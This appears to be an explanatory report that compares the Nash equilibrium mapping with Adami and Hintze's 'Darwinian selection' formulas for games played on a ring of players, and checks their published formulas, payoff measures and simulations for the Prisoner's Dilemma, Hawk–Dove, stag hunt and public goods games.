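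When noise vanishes, the formula always picks a dominant strategy if the game has one. A dominant strategy has the higher payoff in both columns, so it must have the largest payoff in the table. "Coincidence" is therefore too strong a word for these games. Games without a dominant strategy have no such guarantee. In the stag hunt, for example, the formula picks stag over hare only because 4 is the largest number in the table.

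With noise, the neighbour's implied behaviour can affect the forecast even when there is a dominant strategy. The formula is equivalent to a player choosing noisily against a neighbour who cooperates with the implied probability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at β = 1, such a player would cooperate 12% of the time against a cooperator and 27% of the time against a defector. The forecast is a weighted average of these two figures, and is close to 12% because the implied neighbour nearly always cooperates.

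Suppose every player receives a bonus of 10 whenever the neighbour defects. Like the constants that the mapping adds to each column, this bonus leaves everybody's best reply unchanged. But it raises b to 10 and d to 11, so the implied neighbour nearly always defects, and the forecast share of cooperators rises from 12% to 27%.

None of this matters if the gain from cooperating is the same against any neighbour. The two conditional figures are then equal, so it makes no difference how the calculation weights them, and the formula reduces to

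m = tanh(β(a − c)/2).

Ralegankar was surprised that a faulty method had closely matched Adami and Hintze's simulation of the public goods game. It matched because the error cancels out of the forecast. In the three-player game with g = 2 and β = 1, for example, the calculation wrongly implies that each neighbour cooperates with a probability of 66% when the focal player does so with a probability of 42%.

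### The mistake in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Adami and Hintze also published a formula for the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up K so that the other player gains B. Their result was

m = −tanh(β(B − K)/2).

This is negative whenever B exceeds K, so defectors are in the majority. Adami and Hintze took this to confirm the well-known result that cooperation does not evolve in this game on a chain.

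Sarkar and Benjamin tested the formula at the two ends of its range. When B = K, it gives m = 0, meaning that half of the players cooperate. But a cooperator still loses K, so defection is dominant. When K = 0, cooperators lose nothing, so players have no reason to prefer either strategy and half should cooperate. The formula gives a large majority of defectors instead.

The formula is also wrong between these ends. The table compares it with the two calculations Adami and Hintze later used for the public goods game, with B = 5 and β = 1.

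| Cost K | Published formula | Aggregate selection | Darwinian selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.7% |

According to the published formula, more players cooperate as the cost of cooperation rises. Darwinian selection instead gives the expected pattern, in which cooperation falls from 50% as the cost rises.

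Sarkar and Benjamin showed that the results were wrong but did not explain why. Ralegankar traced the errors to two mistakes, one of which was that Adami and Hintze added up the payoffs of all the players. According to their own later argument, this sum describes group selection.

The other error is a missing minus sign. High payoff corresponds to low energy, so a payoff has to change sign when it is converted to an energy. Adami and Hintze explain that this can be done by subtracting each payoff from the largest possible one, but they skip the step on the grounds that it "only adds a global constant". The constant has no effect on the result, but the subtraction also reverses the sign. Without that reversal, populations with the lowest total payoff get the largest weights, and in this game universal defection gives the lowest total.

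Either mistake alone would have produced a majority of cooperators. Correcting only the sign gives +tanh(β(B − K)/2), which is aggregate selection because the payoffs are still added up. Using one player's payoff but keeping the wrong sign gives +tanh(βK/2). Correcting both mistakes gives −tanh(βK/2), the Darwinian selection result in the last column of the table. The two mistakes together also give a majority of defectors, which may be why the mistaken result looked right.

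The error does not affect the two formulas for the three-player public goods game. For that game, Adami and Hintze do subtract each payoff from the largest one, g − 1, and Ralegankar accepts that they did not repeat the error.

Benjamin and Sarkar extended the faulty version to the two-player public goods game, in which r is the reward and K the cost. They obtained m = −tanh(βr), which doesn't contain the cost and gives a majority of free riders for any positive reward. They also calculated the average payoff without noise. For r above K/2, where providing is dominant, they got 0, which is the payoff of two free riders. Two providers would get 2r each.

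Benjamin and Sarkar present these results as errors in Adami and Hintze's approach, and cite Ralegankar's essay for similar conclusions. The Prisoner's Dilemma formula is wrong, but that is only weak evidence against Darwinian selection, because Benjamin and Sarkar did not use the focal player's payoff alone. Using only that payoff gives exactly the mapping's formula for this game. With K = 4, r = 3 and β = 1, the faulty version has 0.2% of players providing, instead of 73%.

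The missing sign and the summed payoffs invalidate one published formula and are easy to correct. The treatment of the neighbour is a broader problem because it is part of the Darwinian selection method itself. It can distort the forecast in any game where the gain from cooperating depends on what the neighbour does.

### Why the names changed

In physics, Hamiltonian dynamics is a way to calculate how a system moves from a function for its energy. Adami and Hintze used the term loosely for their whole approach, including the calculation with one focal player. Later papers, such as *Nash equilibrium mapping vs Hamiltonian dynamics vs Darwinian evolution*, used it only for aggregate selection.

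When Benjamin and Tah replaced both names in 2024, they called "Hamiltonian dynamics" especially misleading. Both calculations belong to equilibrium statistical mechanics, which assigns probabilities to the possible states of a system that has settled down. Neither has generations or a starting population, and β sets how much payoffs matter, not how fast anything happens. The new names describe what the weights depend on, although "selection" still suggests a process.

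Adami and Hintze knew that they were applying equilibrium methods to populations that may never settle down. In games like rock–paper–scissors, for instance, strategies can displace one another in an endless cycle. They argued that the methods remain valid if the population satisfies detailed balance, meaning that in the long run every change happens as often as its reverse. They expected this to hold at least for large populations with little mutation, but left a closer investigation to later work.

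For the three-player public goods game, a simple process leads to the Darwinian selection formula. Players reconsider one at a time, and each chooses between the two strategies with Boltzmann weights based on the current payoffs. The gain from cooperating is always g/3 − 1, so every player who reconsiders cooperates with the same probability, whatever the neighbours are doing. Once everybody has reconsidered at least once, the expected share of cooperators equals the share given by Darwinian selection. In a game where the gain depends on the neighbours, players would respond to their neighbours' actual choices, which the formula cannot represent.

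## When do the two methods agree, and when do they differ?

Both formulas need only the four payoffs and β, so they are easy to compare on any game. *Nash equilibrium mapping vs Hamiltonian dynamics vs Darwinian evolution* reports that they give the same share of cooperators whenever a + d = b + c. The proof takes a few lines and also shows why agreement in these games is weak evidence for either method.

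### The condition for agreement

Rearranging a + d = b + c gives a − c = b − d. The left side is what a player gains by using the first strategy instead of the second against a neighbour who uses the first, and the right side is the same gain against a neighbour who uses the second. The condition therefore means that one strategy beats the other by the same amount whatever the neighbour does.

In the mapping, J is a quarter of the difference between these two gains, so it is zero. The field h is a quarter of their sum, which is (a − c)/2. When J = 0, the term exp(−4βJ) equals 1, and since sinh² + 1 = cosh², the formula becomes

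m = sinh(βh)/cosh(βh) = tanh(β(a − c)/2).

In the Darwinian selection calculation, a is c plus the gain, and b is d plus the same gain. Each weight for the first strategy is therefore the corresponding weight for the second multiplied by e^(β(a − c)), so

m = [(e^(β(a − c)) − 1)(e^(βc) + e^(βd))] / [(e^(β(a − c)) + 1)(e^(βc) + e^(βd))].

The factor e^(βc) + e^(βd) cancels, and what remains is again tanh(β(a − c)/2). That factor contained everything the calculation assumes about the neighbour.

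A game can meet the condition a + d = b + c without a shared resource, although Benjamin and Tah interpret the condition as describing a total resource open to all the players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, a + d is 4 and b + c is 5. Raising d to 2 makes both sums 5. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a player now gets 2 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the neighbour does. At β = 1, this change lowers the mapping's share of cooperators from 28% to 12%, while the share under Darwinian selection stays at about 12%.

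The two forecasts also nearly agree in any game when noise is heavy (small β). Both formulas then reduce to m ≈ βh, so the coupling has no effect to first order in β. In the stag hunt, for example, the mapping gives 47% stag hunters at β = 0.1 and Darwinian selection gives 48%, but at β = 1 they differ by 56 percentage points.

The two methods agree at every level of noise when a + d = b + c, but their forecasts can also coincide without this condition. If a = d and b = c, the two strategies differ only in name, and both methods give each strategy half of the population. The forecast curves may also happen to cross, as they do for Hawk–Dove at β = 1 with an injury of w = 4. There, both methods give about 43.5% hawks near a prize of v = 0.29.

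When the condition holds, the better strategy has the same advantage whatever the neighbour does. Any method that gives that strategy a Boltzmann weight for its fixed advantage will arrive at the same share, however badly the method handles interaction. *Nash equilibrium mapping vs Hamiltonian dynamics vs Darwinian evolution* calls the success of Darwinian selection on these games a "false positive". That is fair, but the mapping's success on them is no better as evidence, because these games don't test how either method handles interaction.

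Benjamin and Tah compare the methods on five measures: magnetization (m), susceptibility, correlation, average payoff and payoff capacity. In the public goods game, the methods can differ only on the last two, which use payoffs. Susceptibility is the slope of m, and the correlation between two players is m² at every distance because the smaller eigenvalue of the mapping's transfer matrix is exactly zero when J = 0. The part of the correlation that depends on distance, which Benjamin and Tah call negligible, is therefore absent in this game.

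### The same shares with different payoffs

In the public goods game with a reward of r = 1 and a cost of K = 4, the payoffs are a = 2, b = −1, c = 3 and d = 0, so providing lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the neighbour does. At β = 1, 27% of players provide under both methods.

Each provider lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises a neighbour's by 3, a net gain of 2. With 26.9% of players providing, the average payoff is 2 × 0.269, or about 0.54 per game, if players choose independently.

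The Darwinian selection calculation gives a different figure. It multiplies each payoff by its Boltzmann weight:

| Focal player | Neighbour | Payoff | Weight | Payoff × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provides | Provides | 2 | 7.39 | 14.78 |
| Provides | Free rides | −1 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Free rides | Provides | 3 | 20.09 | 60.26 |
| Free rides | Free rides | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 28.84 | 74.67 |

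Dividing 74.67 by 28.84 gives an average payoff of 2.59. No population can earn this much, because the average is 2 when everybody provides and each free rider lowers it.

The error arises because Adami and Hintze's weights leave out the neighbour's cost of providing. The two rows of the table in which the neighbour provides have 27.47 of the total weight of 28.84, so the calculation implies that 95% of neighbours provide, although only 27% of players do.

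As noise vanishes, the calculated average rises to 3, the payoff of exploiting a provider, while the share of providers falls to zero. Ralegankar found the same contradiction in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Benjamin and Tah conclude from this limit that the equilibrium mixes cooperation and defection, but a mixture would need some providers.

When providing is dominant, the error is smaller and harder to notice. With r = 3, the method calculates an average of 5.70, whereas independent players with the same 73% share of providers would average 4.39. As noise vanishes, both figures tend to 6, which is what two providers earn. The method gets the average right in that limit because the focal player does best with a provider as a neighbour, and everyone in the population is a provider.

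### Which payoffs does the comparison use?

The average-payoff test counts heavily against Darwinian selection, but the published version of the test uses different payoffs for the two methods. Benjamin and Tah put the original payoffs into the Darwinian selection formula. They use adjusted payoffs, with each column's average subtracted from its entries, for both the mapping and the simulation's payoff capacity.

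In the public goods game, the adjusted payoff is h for a provider and −h for a free rider, whatever the neighbour does. The mapping's average payoff is therefore

h × tanh(βh).

For r = 1, K = 4 and β = 1, h is −0.5 and the average payoff is 0.23. Darwinian selection gives 2.59, and the players would earn 0.54 in the original game. (Benjamin and Tah's general formula has b + d where the derivation requires b − d, but the error has no effect here because d = 0.) If the Darwinian selection formula also uses the adjusted table, it gives 0.23 too, so the methods agree on payoffs as well as shares.

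The adjusted table keeps the game's Nash equilibrium but not its Pareto optimum, as Benjamin and Dash acknowledge. Two free riders now get 0.5 each, and two providers get −0.5 each. The average payoff from this table therefore does not measure how well a population does in the original dilemma.

The mapping's average payoff is also a poor indicator of how many players cooperate. The expression h × tanh(βh) has the same value for h and −h, so the average is 0.23 both at r = 1, where 27% of players cooperate, and at r = 3, where 73% do. In the original game, the averages are 0.54 and 4.39. Benjamin and Tah nevertheless conclude that average payoff and payoff capacity are the best indicators of cooperative behaviour.

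Payoff capacity, the counterpart of a magnet's specific heat, has the same defect. It measures how strongly the average payoff responds to β and equals a variance of payoffs. For the mapping in this game, it is h²/cosh²(βh), which does not depend on the sign of h.

Benjamin and Tah argue that Darwinian selection gets the payoff capacity wrong at very high noise. Without a fine for free riding, the capacity at β = 0 is (2r − K)²/16 under the mapping, which is lowest at r = K/2, where the majority changes. Under Darwinian selection it is (4r² + K²)/8, which is lowest at r = 0. They take the position of the minimum as each method's prediction of the Nash equilibrium, and so conclude that Darwinian selection puts the equilibrium in the wrong place.

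At β = 0, however, every player chooses between the two strategies with equal probability under both methods. With r = 1 and K = 4, the four payoffs 2, −1, 3 and 0 are then equally likely. Their mean is 1 and their variance is 2.5, which matches the Darwinian selection formula. The mapping gives 0.25, which is the variance in the adjusted table. Each variance is correct for its own table, but neither gives any information about an equilibrium.

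A fair payoff test would calculate what players earn in the original game when they are arranged as each method implies. The mapping passes this test, with a payoff of 0.54. Darwinian selection still fails because it pairs each player with a neighbour who behaves unlike anyone in the population.

### Hawk–Dove

In Hawk–Dove, the methods also disagree about shares. With prize v and injury w, a + d = −w and b + c = 0, so the condition fails for any positive injury. The coupling is J = −w/4 and the field is h = (2v − w)/4. The table shows the share of hawks for w = 4 and β = 1. The last column gives v/w, the probability of playing Hawk in the mixed equilibrium of the two-player game.

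| Prize v | Mapping | Darwinian selection | Two-player mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 67% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 87% | 50% |
| 3 | 54% | 95% | 75% |

Sarkar and Benjamin found that the majority strategy under the mapping changes at v = w/2 for every level of noise. This threshold is reasonable because, at that prize, Hawk and Dove earn the same against an opponent who is equally likely to play either, and the mixed equilibrium also gives each strategy a probability of one half.

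In the Darwinian selection calculation the crossing point moves with the noise. Setting the weights for Hawk and Dove equal gives

sinh(βv) = (1 − e^(−βw))/2.

For w = 4, hawks become the majority at v = 1.64 when β = 0.1, at v = 0.47 when β = 1 and at v = 0.10 when β = 5. As noise vanishes, this threshold falls to zero, so any positive prize makes everyone a hawk.

The reason is again that the calculation tends to give players neighbours whose choices benefit them. The largest payoff in the table is v, which a hawk gets from a dove. At v = 1 and β = 1, the calculation implies that 91% of neighbours are doves, although 67% of players are hawks. Hawks therefore rarely meet other hawks, and injury has little effect on the forecast. With v = 2, raising the injury from 4 to 10 leaves the forecast at 87% hawks, while the mixed equilibrium falls from 50% to 20%.

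The cost of injury, w, also has little effect on the share of doves under the mapping. Sarkar and Benjamin conclude that a higher cost makes a larger fraction of players choose Dove, but with v = 2 and β = 1, their formula gives a share that rises from 50% at w = 4 to 51.3% at w = 6, then falls to 50.7% at w = 10. A larger w lowers the field, which favours doves, but it also makes the coupling more negative, which favours alternation and pulls the share back towards half.

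In the mapping, neighbours can tend to make opposite choices even when hawks and doves are almost equally common. At v = 1 and β = 1, hawks make up 46% of the population, but only 7% of the players to the right of a hawk are hawks. Benjamin and Tah give a formula for the correlation between players, which runs from −1 when they always differ to +1 when they always match. For immediate neighbours in this example, it gives −0.73. The corresponding Darwinian selection formula, m², gives +0.11. It can never be negative, even when neighbours tend to differ, because it treats the two players as separate focal players, each with their own neighbour.

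As noise vanishes, the mapping's chain settles into alternating hawks and doves for any prize between 0 and w. This is one of the chain's equilibria. Darwinian selection tends to a population of hawks, in which everybody would gain by switching to Dove.

The payoffs show the same conflict. When a hawk meets a dove, one gains what the other loses, and when two hawks meet, both lose, so the average payoff in this version of the game can never exceed zero. At v = 1 and β = 1, the mapping's chain gives −0.13 per game in the original payoffs. The Darwinian selection calculation gives +0.55, which rises to 1, the value of the prize, as noise vanishes, even though everyone in an actual population of hawks would get −4.

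### The stag hunt

Benjamin and Tah compare the formulas on Hawk–Dove and the public goods game, where players either want to differ from their neighbours or have no reason to care what their neighbours do. The stag hunt figures below were calculated for this report from the two formulas. With a = 4, b = 0 and c = d = 3, the coupling is J = 1 and the field is h = −0.5.

At β = 1, the mapping gives m = −0.97, or about 2% stag hunters. Under Darwinian selection, the weights for hunting stag are 54.6 and 1, and those for hunting hare are both 20.1, so the share of stag hunters is 55.6/95.8, or 58%.

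In any symmetric game, the mapping predicts that the majority will choose the risk-dominant strategy, which is the one that earns more on average against an opponent equally likely to make either choice. Against such an opponent, stag earns an average of 2 and hare earns 3, so the majority chooses hare. The rule holds because h is half the difference between the two strategies' average payoffs against this opponent, and m always has the same sign as h.

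The coupling J then enlarges that majority. J rewards matching on stag and matching on hare equally, but it makes each player likely to copy neighbours whom the field h already tilts towards hare. Only 2% of players hunt stag, whereas 27% would under the same field without J. The few stag hunters tend to cluster, and about 36% of the players to the right of a stag hunter also hunt stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the mapping's cooperators tend to be spread apart.

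As noise falls (as β rises), Darwinian selection comes to favor the strategy with the largest single payoff, which here is 4, for hunting stag with a partner. With the same payoffs throughout, the calculation gives a majority of hare hunters below β = 0.61 and a majority of stag hunters above it, with the share of stag hunters reaching 98.7% at β = 5.

Darwinian selection fails less clearly in the stag hunt than in Hawk–Dove. When players want to match, the largest payoff in the table always belongs to one of the two matching outcomes, the one that is better for both players. In the limit of no noise, Darwinian selection therefore gives the better of the two Nash equilibria. The Nash equilibrium mapping gives the other, which is safer for a player unsure what the neighbour will do.

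The objection to Darwinian selection is that its answer can change even when best replies do not. Suppose every player receives a bonus of 2 when the neighbour hunts hare, so that b = 2 and d = 5. As with the bonus in the Prisoner's Dilemma, best replies stay the same, and the mapping still gives 2%. But the Darwinian selection share drops from 58% to 27%, and it now tends to zero as noise vanishes.

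Players who could agree on the better outcome would have reason to respond this way, because the bonus makes joint hare hunting better for both of them than joint stag hunting. But the calculation includes no agreement between players. It makes a neighbour's strategy more probable when that strategy gives the focal player a high payoff, and in Hawk–Dove the same step gives every hawk a dove to exploit.

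### Two sources of disagreement

The gap between the forecasts has two causes, which become visible when each payoff is split into parts. With +1 for the first strategy and −1 for the second, the payoff of a player who chooses s₁ against a neighbour who chooses s₂ is

(a + b + c + d)/4 + J·s₁·s₂ + h·s₁ + k·s₂,

where k·s₂ is Galam and Walliser's "altruistic" term, with k = (a − b + c − d)/4. The mapping removes this term, but Darwinian selection keeps it. Adding up the weights over the neighbour's two choices gives the odds of the first strategy against the second:

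e^(2βh) × cosh(β(k + J)) / cosh(β(k − J)).

If J is zero, the fraction equals 1, k has no effect, and the two methods agree. Otherwise, k changes the forecast, even though it gives the player no reason to choose one strategy over the other.

Removing k would repair this part of the method. The cosh terms would then be equal, because cosh has the same value for J and −J, and the formula would become m = tanh(βh). This describes a player who makes a noisy choice against a neighbour equally likely to play either strategy. Such a player would hunt stag with probability 27%. With w = 4, the player would play Hawk with probability 27% at v = 1 and 73% at v = 3.

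These figures still differ from the mapping's 2%, 46% and 54% because, in the mapping's chain, neighbours respond to each other and the coupling has double weight. Darwinian selection leaves out this mutual response, with or without k. But since the mapping exaggerates the coupling, a disagreement between the two methods does not show that the mapping is right. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with d = 0.5 and β = 5, for example, the double weight leads the mapping to predict an implausible 37% cooperators, while Darwinian selection predicts almost none.

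The table gives the forecast share of players using the first strategy, which is Hawk in Hawk–Dove and the cooperative choice in the other games.

| Game | J | Mapping, β = 1 | Darwinian selection, β = 1 | Mapping, β = 5 | Darwinian selection, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (r = 1, K = 4) | 0 | 27% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (d = 1) | −0.25 | 28% | 12% | 7% | below 0.01% |
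| Prisoner's Dilemma (d = 0.5) | −0.375 | 35% | 12% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| Hawk–Dove (v = 1, w = 4) | −1 | 46% | 67% | 50% | 99.3% |
| Hawk–Dove (v = 3, w = 4) | −1 | 54% | 95% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 2% | 58% | below 0.01% | 98.7% |

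## Which method do computer simulations support?

The two formulas give different predictions for Hawk–Dove, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt. Both research groups ran agent-based simulations to support their formulas, and each reported that the results closely matched its own. Both reports can be true, because a simulation tests a formula only for the game and updating rule programmed into it.

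### Adami and Hintze's ring of 1,024 players

Adami and Hintze simulated the three-player public goods game on a ring of 1,024 players who started with random strategies. At each update, the program picks one player and calculates the payoff from the group that this player forms with both neighbours. It then calculates what the other strategy would earn in the same place, with the neighbours unchanged. The player switches with probability

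1/(1 + exp(−β × gain from switching)).

Physicists call this rule Glauber dynamics. At β = 5, a player who would gain a third of a unit switches with probability 84%, and one who would lose a third switches with probability 16%. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would make players prefer the worse strategy. Cooperation rises with the multiplier g in the published results, so the program presumably had the sign right.)

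Adami and Hintze averaged 100 runs at each value of g, in steps of 0.1, for three values of β. Each run lasted 2 million updates, or about 2,000 per player. The majority strategy changed from defection to cooperation at g = 3, as their Darwinian selection formula predicts.

The match was bound to be close. The gain from cooperating does not depend on the neighbours, so once every player has had a turn, which takes about 7,700 updates on average, the ring is equivalent to 1,024 independent tosses of a weighted coin. A hundred runs give 102,400 tosses, so the standard error of the share of cooperators is at most 0.16 percentage points, which is why the error bands on the published graph are barely visible.

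Adami and Hintze describe the rule as adopting a competitor's strategy, but the "competitor" is just the strategy that the player isn't using. Players don't compare their payoffs with a neighbour's or copy a successful player. If they copied their neighbours, a ring made up entirely of defectors would never change, but under this rule, with g = 2 and β = 5, a player in that ring who gets a turn starts cooperating with probability 16%.

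### The simulations behind the mapping

*Nash equilibrium mapping vs Hamiltonian dynamics vs Darwinian evolution* compares the formulas with simulations of Hawk–Dove and the two-player public goods game. The mapping matches the simulations on shares and average payoffs in both games. Darwinian selection matches them on shares only in the public goods game, and does not match them on average payoffs in either game.

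Benjamin and Tah extended this work in 2024 with a ring of 1,000 players and a million updates, an average of 1,000 per player. Their program also starts from random strategies, picks one player at a time and compares the player's current payoff with the payoff from the other strategy. They describe the payoff as coming from one nearest neighbour, without specifying left or right, whereas Adami and Hintze's players interact with both neighbours.

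Benjamin and Tah's flip rule is also unclear. They calculate the same switching probability as Adami and Hintze, but have the player switch whenever it exceeds 0.5. This happens exactly when the other strategy has the higher payoff, so players would always pick the better strategy and β would have no effect. In the public goods game with r = 1 and K = 4, everybody would free ride after one turn, even at a β where the formulas predict 27% providers. Yet they report random choices in their simulation as β approaches zero. The program therefore probably compares the probability with a random number between 0 and 1, as is usual.

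The simulations agree with the Nash equilibrium mapping about where the majority changes in both games, but with Darwinian selection only in the public goods game. The public goods simulations vary one payoff at a time and include a fine f for free riding, which makes the gain from providing r − K/2 + f. With K = 6 and f = 1, the majority changes at r = 2, and with r = 3 and f = 1, it changes at K = 8. The gain is zero at both points. The Hawk–Dove simulations set the injury at w = 4 and vary the prize v, and the majority changes at v = 2.

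### Five measures, but only one test in the public goods game

Benjamin and Tah compare the methods on five measures, each adapted from a property of magnets. The table explains the measures and gives the mapping's formulas for the public goods game, with values calculated at r = 1, K = 4, β = 1 and no fine.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula when J = 0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetization | Share of providers minus share of free riders | m = tanh(βh) | −0.46 |
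| Average payoff | What a player earns per game, in the adjusted payoffs | hm | 0.23 |
| Reward susceptibility | How fast m rises with the reward r, divided by β | (1 − m²)/2 | 0.39 |
| Correlation | How often two players at a given distance match, from −1 (never) to +1 (always) | m² | 0.21 |
| Payoff capacity | How strongly the average payoff responds to β | h²(1 − m²) | 0.20 |

Every formula in the table contains only m and h. Since h follows from the payoffs, a simulation that gets m right will also get the other four quantities right. Benjamin and Tah report that the mapping and the simulation agree on all five, but for this game the five agreements count as only one successful test.

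The correlation measure can mislead for the same reason. Benjamin and Tah's program updates two players, then adds 1 to a running total if their strategies match and subtracts 1 if they differ. With r = 3, K = 6 and f = 1, they found the same correlation at every distance along the ring. But the players in this game choose independently, and they match more than half the time only because one strategy is more common.

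The next table shows which methods Benjamin and Tah report as matching the simulations, including the earlier results for magnetization and average payoff.

| Measure | Public goods game | Hawk–Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetization | Mapping, Darwinian selection | Mapping |
| Average payoff | Mapping | Mapping |
| Susceptibility | Mapping, Darwinian selection | Mapping |
| Correlation | Mapping, Darwinian selection | Mapping |
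| Payoff capacity | Mapping; Darwinian selection except at very high noise | Mapping |

In the public goods game, aggregate selection doesn't match the simulations on any of these measures. Its forecast doesn't depend on the cost K, so its susceptibility to cost is always zero. Benjamin and Tah did not apply it to Hawk–Dove.

The two methods give identical shares in a public goods game because J = 0 there, so both groups could report a close match with simulations. Simulations can distinguish between the methods only in the Hawk–Dove game, where J is negative.

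### How close is the match in Hawk–Dove?

The rule that Benjamin and Tah describe, with one neighbour and a random element, is simple enough to solve without a computer. Take v = 1, w = 4 and β = 1. Playing Hawk instead of Dove loses 3 against a Hawk and gains 1 against a Dove. A player who gets a turn therefore ends it as a Hawk with probability 5% if the neighbour is a Hawk and 73% if the neighbour is a Dove. In the long run, the neighbour is as likely to be a Hawk as anybody else, so the share of hawks, x, must satisfy

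x = 0.05x + 0.73(1 − x).

The simulated rule gives 43% hawks, while the mapping predicts 46% and Darwinian selection 67%. At v = 3, the figures are 57%, 54% and 95% respectively. At v = w/2, both the simulated rule and the mapping give exactly half hawks at every noise level. The Hawk–Dove results are therefore evidence against Darwinian selection, which assumes a neighbour who suits the focal player, whereas the simulation uses the player's actual neighbour.

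The evidence for the mapping is weaker, since both its forecast and the simulated share are near 50% for all three prizes. The correlation between immediate neighbours is a harder test. At v = 2 and β = 1, the mapping gives −0.76, whereas the one-neighbour rule gives −0.46. Benjamin and Tah report close agreement at this prize, so either their program differs from their description or the agreement is less close than they suggest. Counting both neighbours would make the match exact at v = 2, though not at other prizes.

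The simulated susceptibility isn't an independent check either. A direct test would raise the prize slightly and count how many players switch. Benjamin and Tah instead measure the variance of m during a run and multiply it by a half, the rate at which the mapping's field h rises with the prize. (The variance must also be multiplied by the number of players, a step missing from their description.) This shortcut is valid if the players behave like the mapping's chain, which is what the test should establish. Under the one-neighbour rule at v = 2 and β = 1, the shortcut gives 0.18, while the actual slope of m is 0.12 and the mapping predicts 0.07.

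A ring of 1,000 players may also be too short when noise is low. At v = 2 and β = 5, correlations in the mapping's chain extend over about 11,000 players, so a simulation of 1,000 would not show how an infinite chain behaves.

Benjamin and Tah also misread the direction of the effect. Their payoff table lists Hawk as the first strategy, so m = +1 means a population of hawks, but they interpret it as a population of doves and conclude that a larger prize moves players towards Dove. Benjamin and Dash had used the same mapping four years earlier and correctly reported the opposite. The mapping's share of hawks rises from 46% at v = 1 to 54% at v = 3. The mistake does not affect how well the curves match, but it reverses the conclusion about cooperation.

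### Why the preferred measures are weak evidence

Benjamin and Tah prefer average payoff and payoff capacity because Darwinian selection fails to match the simulation on these two measures in both games. On the other three measures, whether it matches depends on the game. If the simulation is a reliable standard, this is a reason to use the two measures to tell the methods apart, but it is not a reason to use them to measure cooperation.

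Payoff capacity is unreliable even for separating the methods, because which method the simulation supports depends on the payoff table used. In the public goods game with r = 1, K = 4 and β = 0, every player tosses a fair coin. With the adjusted payoffs that Benjamin and Tah use for this game, the variance of the total payoff divided by the number of players is 0.25, which matches the mapping's value.

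Now suppose the simulation uses the original payoffs and each player collects from the game with the right-hand neighbour. Each provider then loses 1 and gives a neighbour 3, adding 2 to the total payoff. The variance per player is 1. The mapping still gives 0.25 and Darwinian selection gives 2.5, but aggregate selection gives exactly 1. With the same players making the same random choices, the simulation would thus support aggregate selection, which both research groups reject.

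### What a match can show

Ralegankar explains why a simulation of this kind should agree with a magnet formula. Physicists had already shown that in a potential game, Glauber dynamics settles into the Boltzmann weights of the corresponding magnet. Ralegankar's example is a game on a square grid with a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 1.5 and d = 0, which makes the field zero. The simulated results fall on the exact curve that Lars Onsager derived for a square-grid magnet.

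If the simulated payoffs correspond to the mapping's energy, the simulation and the formula calculate the same thing in two ways. Agreement between them shows that the algebra and the program are free of serious mistakes, which is useful in a literature where one published formula had the wrong sign. But it is not evidence that people or animals choose this way. Both the simulation and the mapping assume that players sit on a ring, know what the other strategy would earn, and make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more. Neither Adami and Hintze nor Benjamin and Tah test these assumptions against observed behaviour or estimate β for a real population.

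A simulation could still show where the mapping departs from the game it is supposed to represent, if it covered games in which the two clearly differ. Benjamin and Tah suggest the Prisoner's Dilemma as a next step. The table shows the solution of their one-neighbour rule for that game and the stag hunt, using the same payoffs as before.

| Game | β | Cooperators under the one-neighbour rule | Mapping | Darwinian selection |
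|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (d = 1) | 1 | 23% | 28% | 12% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (d = 1) | 5 | 0.7% | 7% | below 0.01% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (d = 0.5) | 5 | 7% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 15% | 2% | 58% |

Neither method matches the rule in these games. In the stag hunt, the mapping correctly predicts which strategy most players choose but predicts far too few stag hunters, while Darwinian selection predicts the wrong majority. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with d = 0.5, the mapping predicts about five times as many cooperators as the rule produces because it gives the coupling double weight.

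## Is the outcome of the mapping a Nash equilibrium?

The mapping's prediction is not a Nash equilibrium if there is any noise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every cooperator would earn more by defecting, so no Nash equilibrium contains cooperators. But the mapping gives a positive share of cooperators at every finite β. Sarkar and Benjamin nevertheless write that the magnetization gives the Nash equilibrium strategy in the infinite-player limit.

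A weaker claim holds for some games but fails for some Prisoner's Dilemmas, because the mapping gives the coupling J double weight relative to the field h. The claim is that the forecast describes players who usually choose the better strategy, and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as their mistakes disappear. Economists worked out in the 1990s how such players behave, so the claim can be checked.

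### Logit response and potential games

Under logit response, a player picks each strategy with a probability proportional to the exponential of β times its payoff. With two strategies, this is the Glauber rule from Adami and Hintze's simulation, where players respond to their neighbours' current choices. In *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, Blume and Durlauf attribute the randomness either to personal circumstances that the modeller can't observe or to limited rationality.

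Lawrence Blume connected this rule to magnets in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993). If the game has a potential and players revise their choices one at a time by logit response, the population settles into a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of each arrangement is proportional to the exponential of β times its potential. Individual players keep switching, but these probabilities stop changing.

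Every symmetric game with two players and two strategies has a potential. With +1 for the first strategy and −1 for the second, it is

V = J·s₁·s₂ + h·(s₁ + s₂).

The table shows this check for the Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 0.5, where J = −0.375 and h = −0.625.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Potential V |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | −1.625 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 0 and 5 | 0.375 |
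| Both defect | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.875 |

A player who switches to defection gains 2 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, and the potential rises by the same amount in each case. The potential does not measure the switch's effect on the other player.

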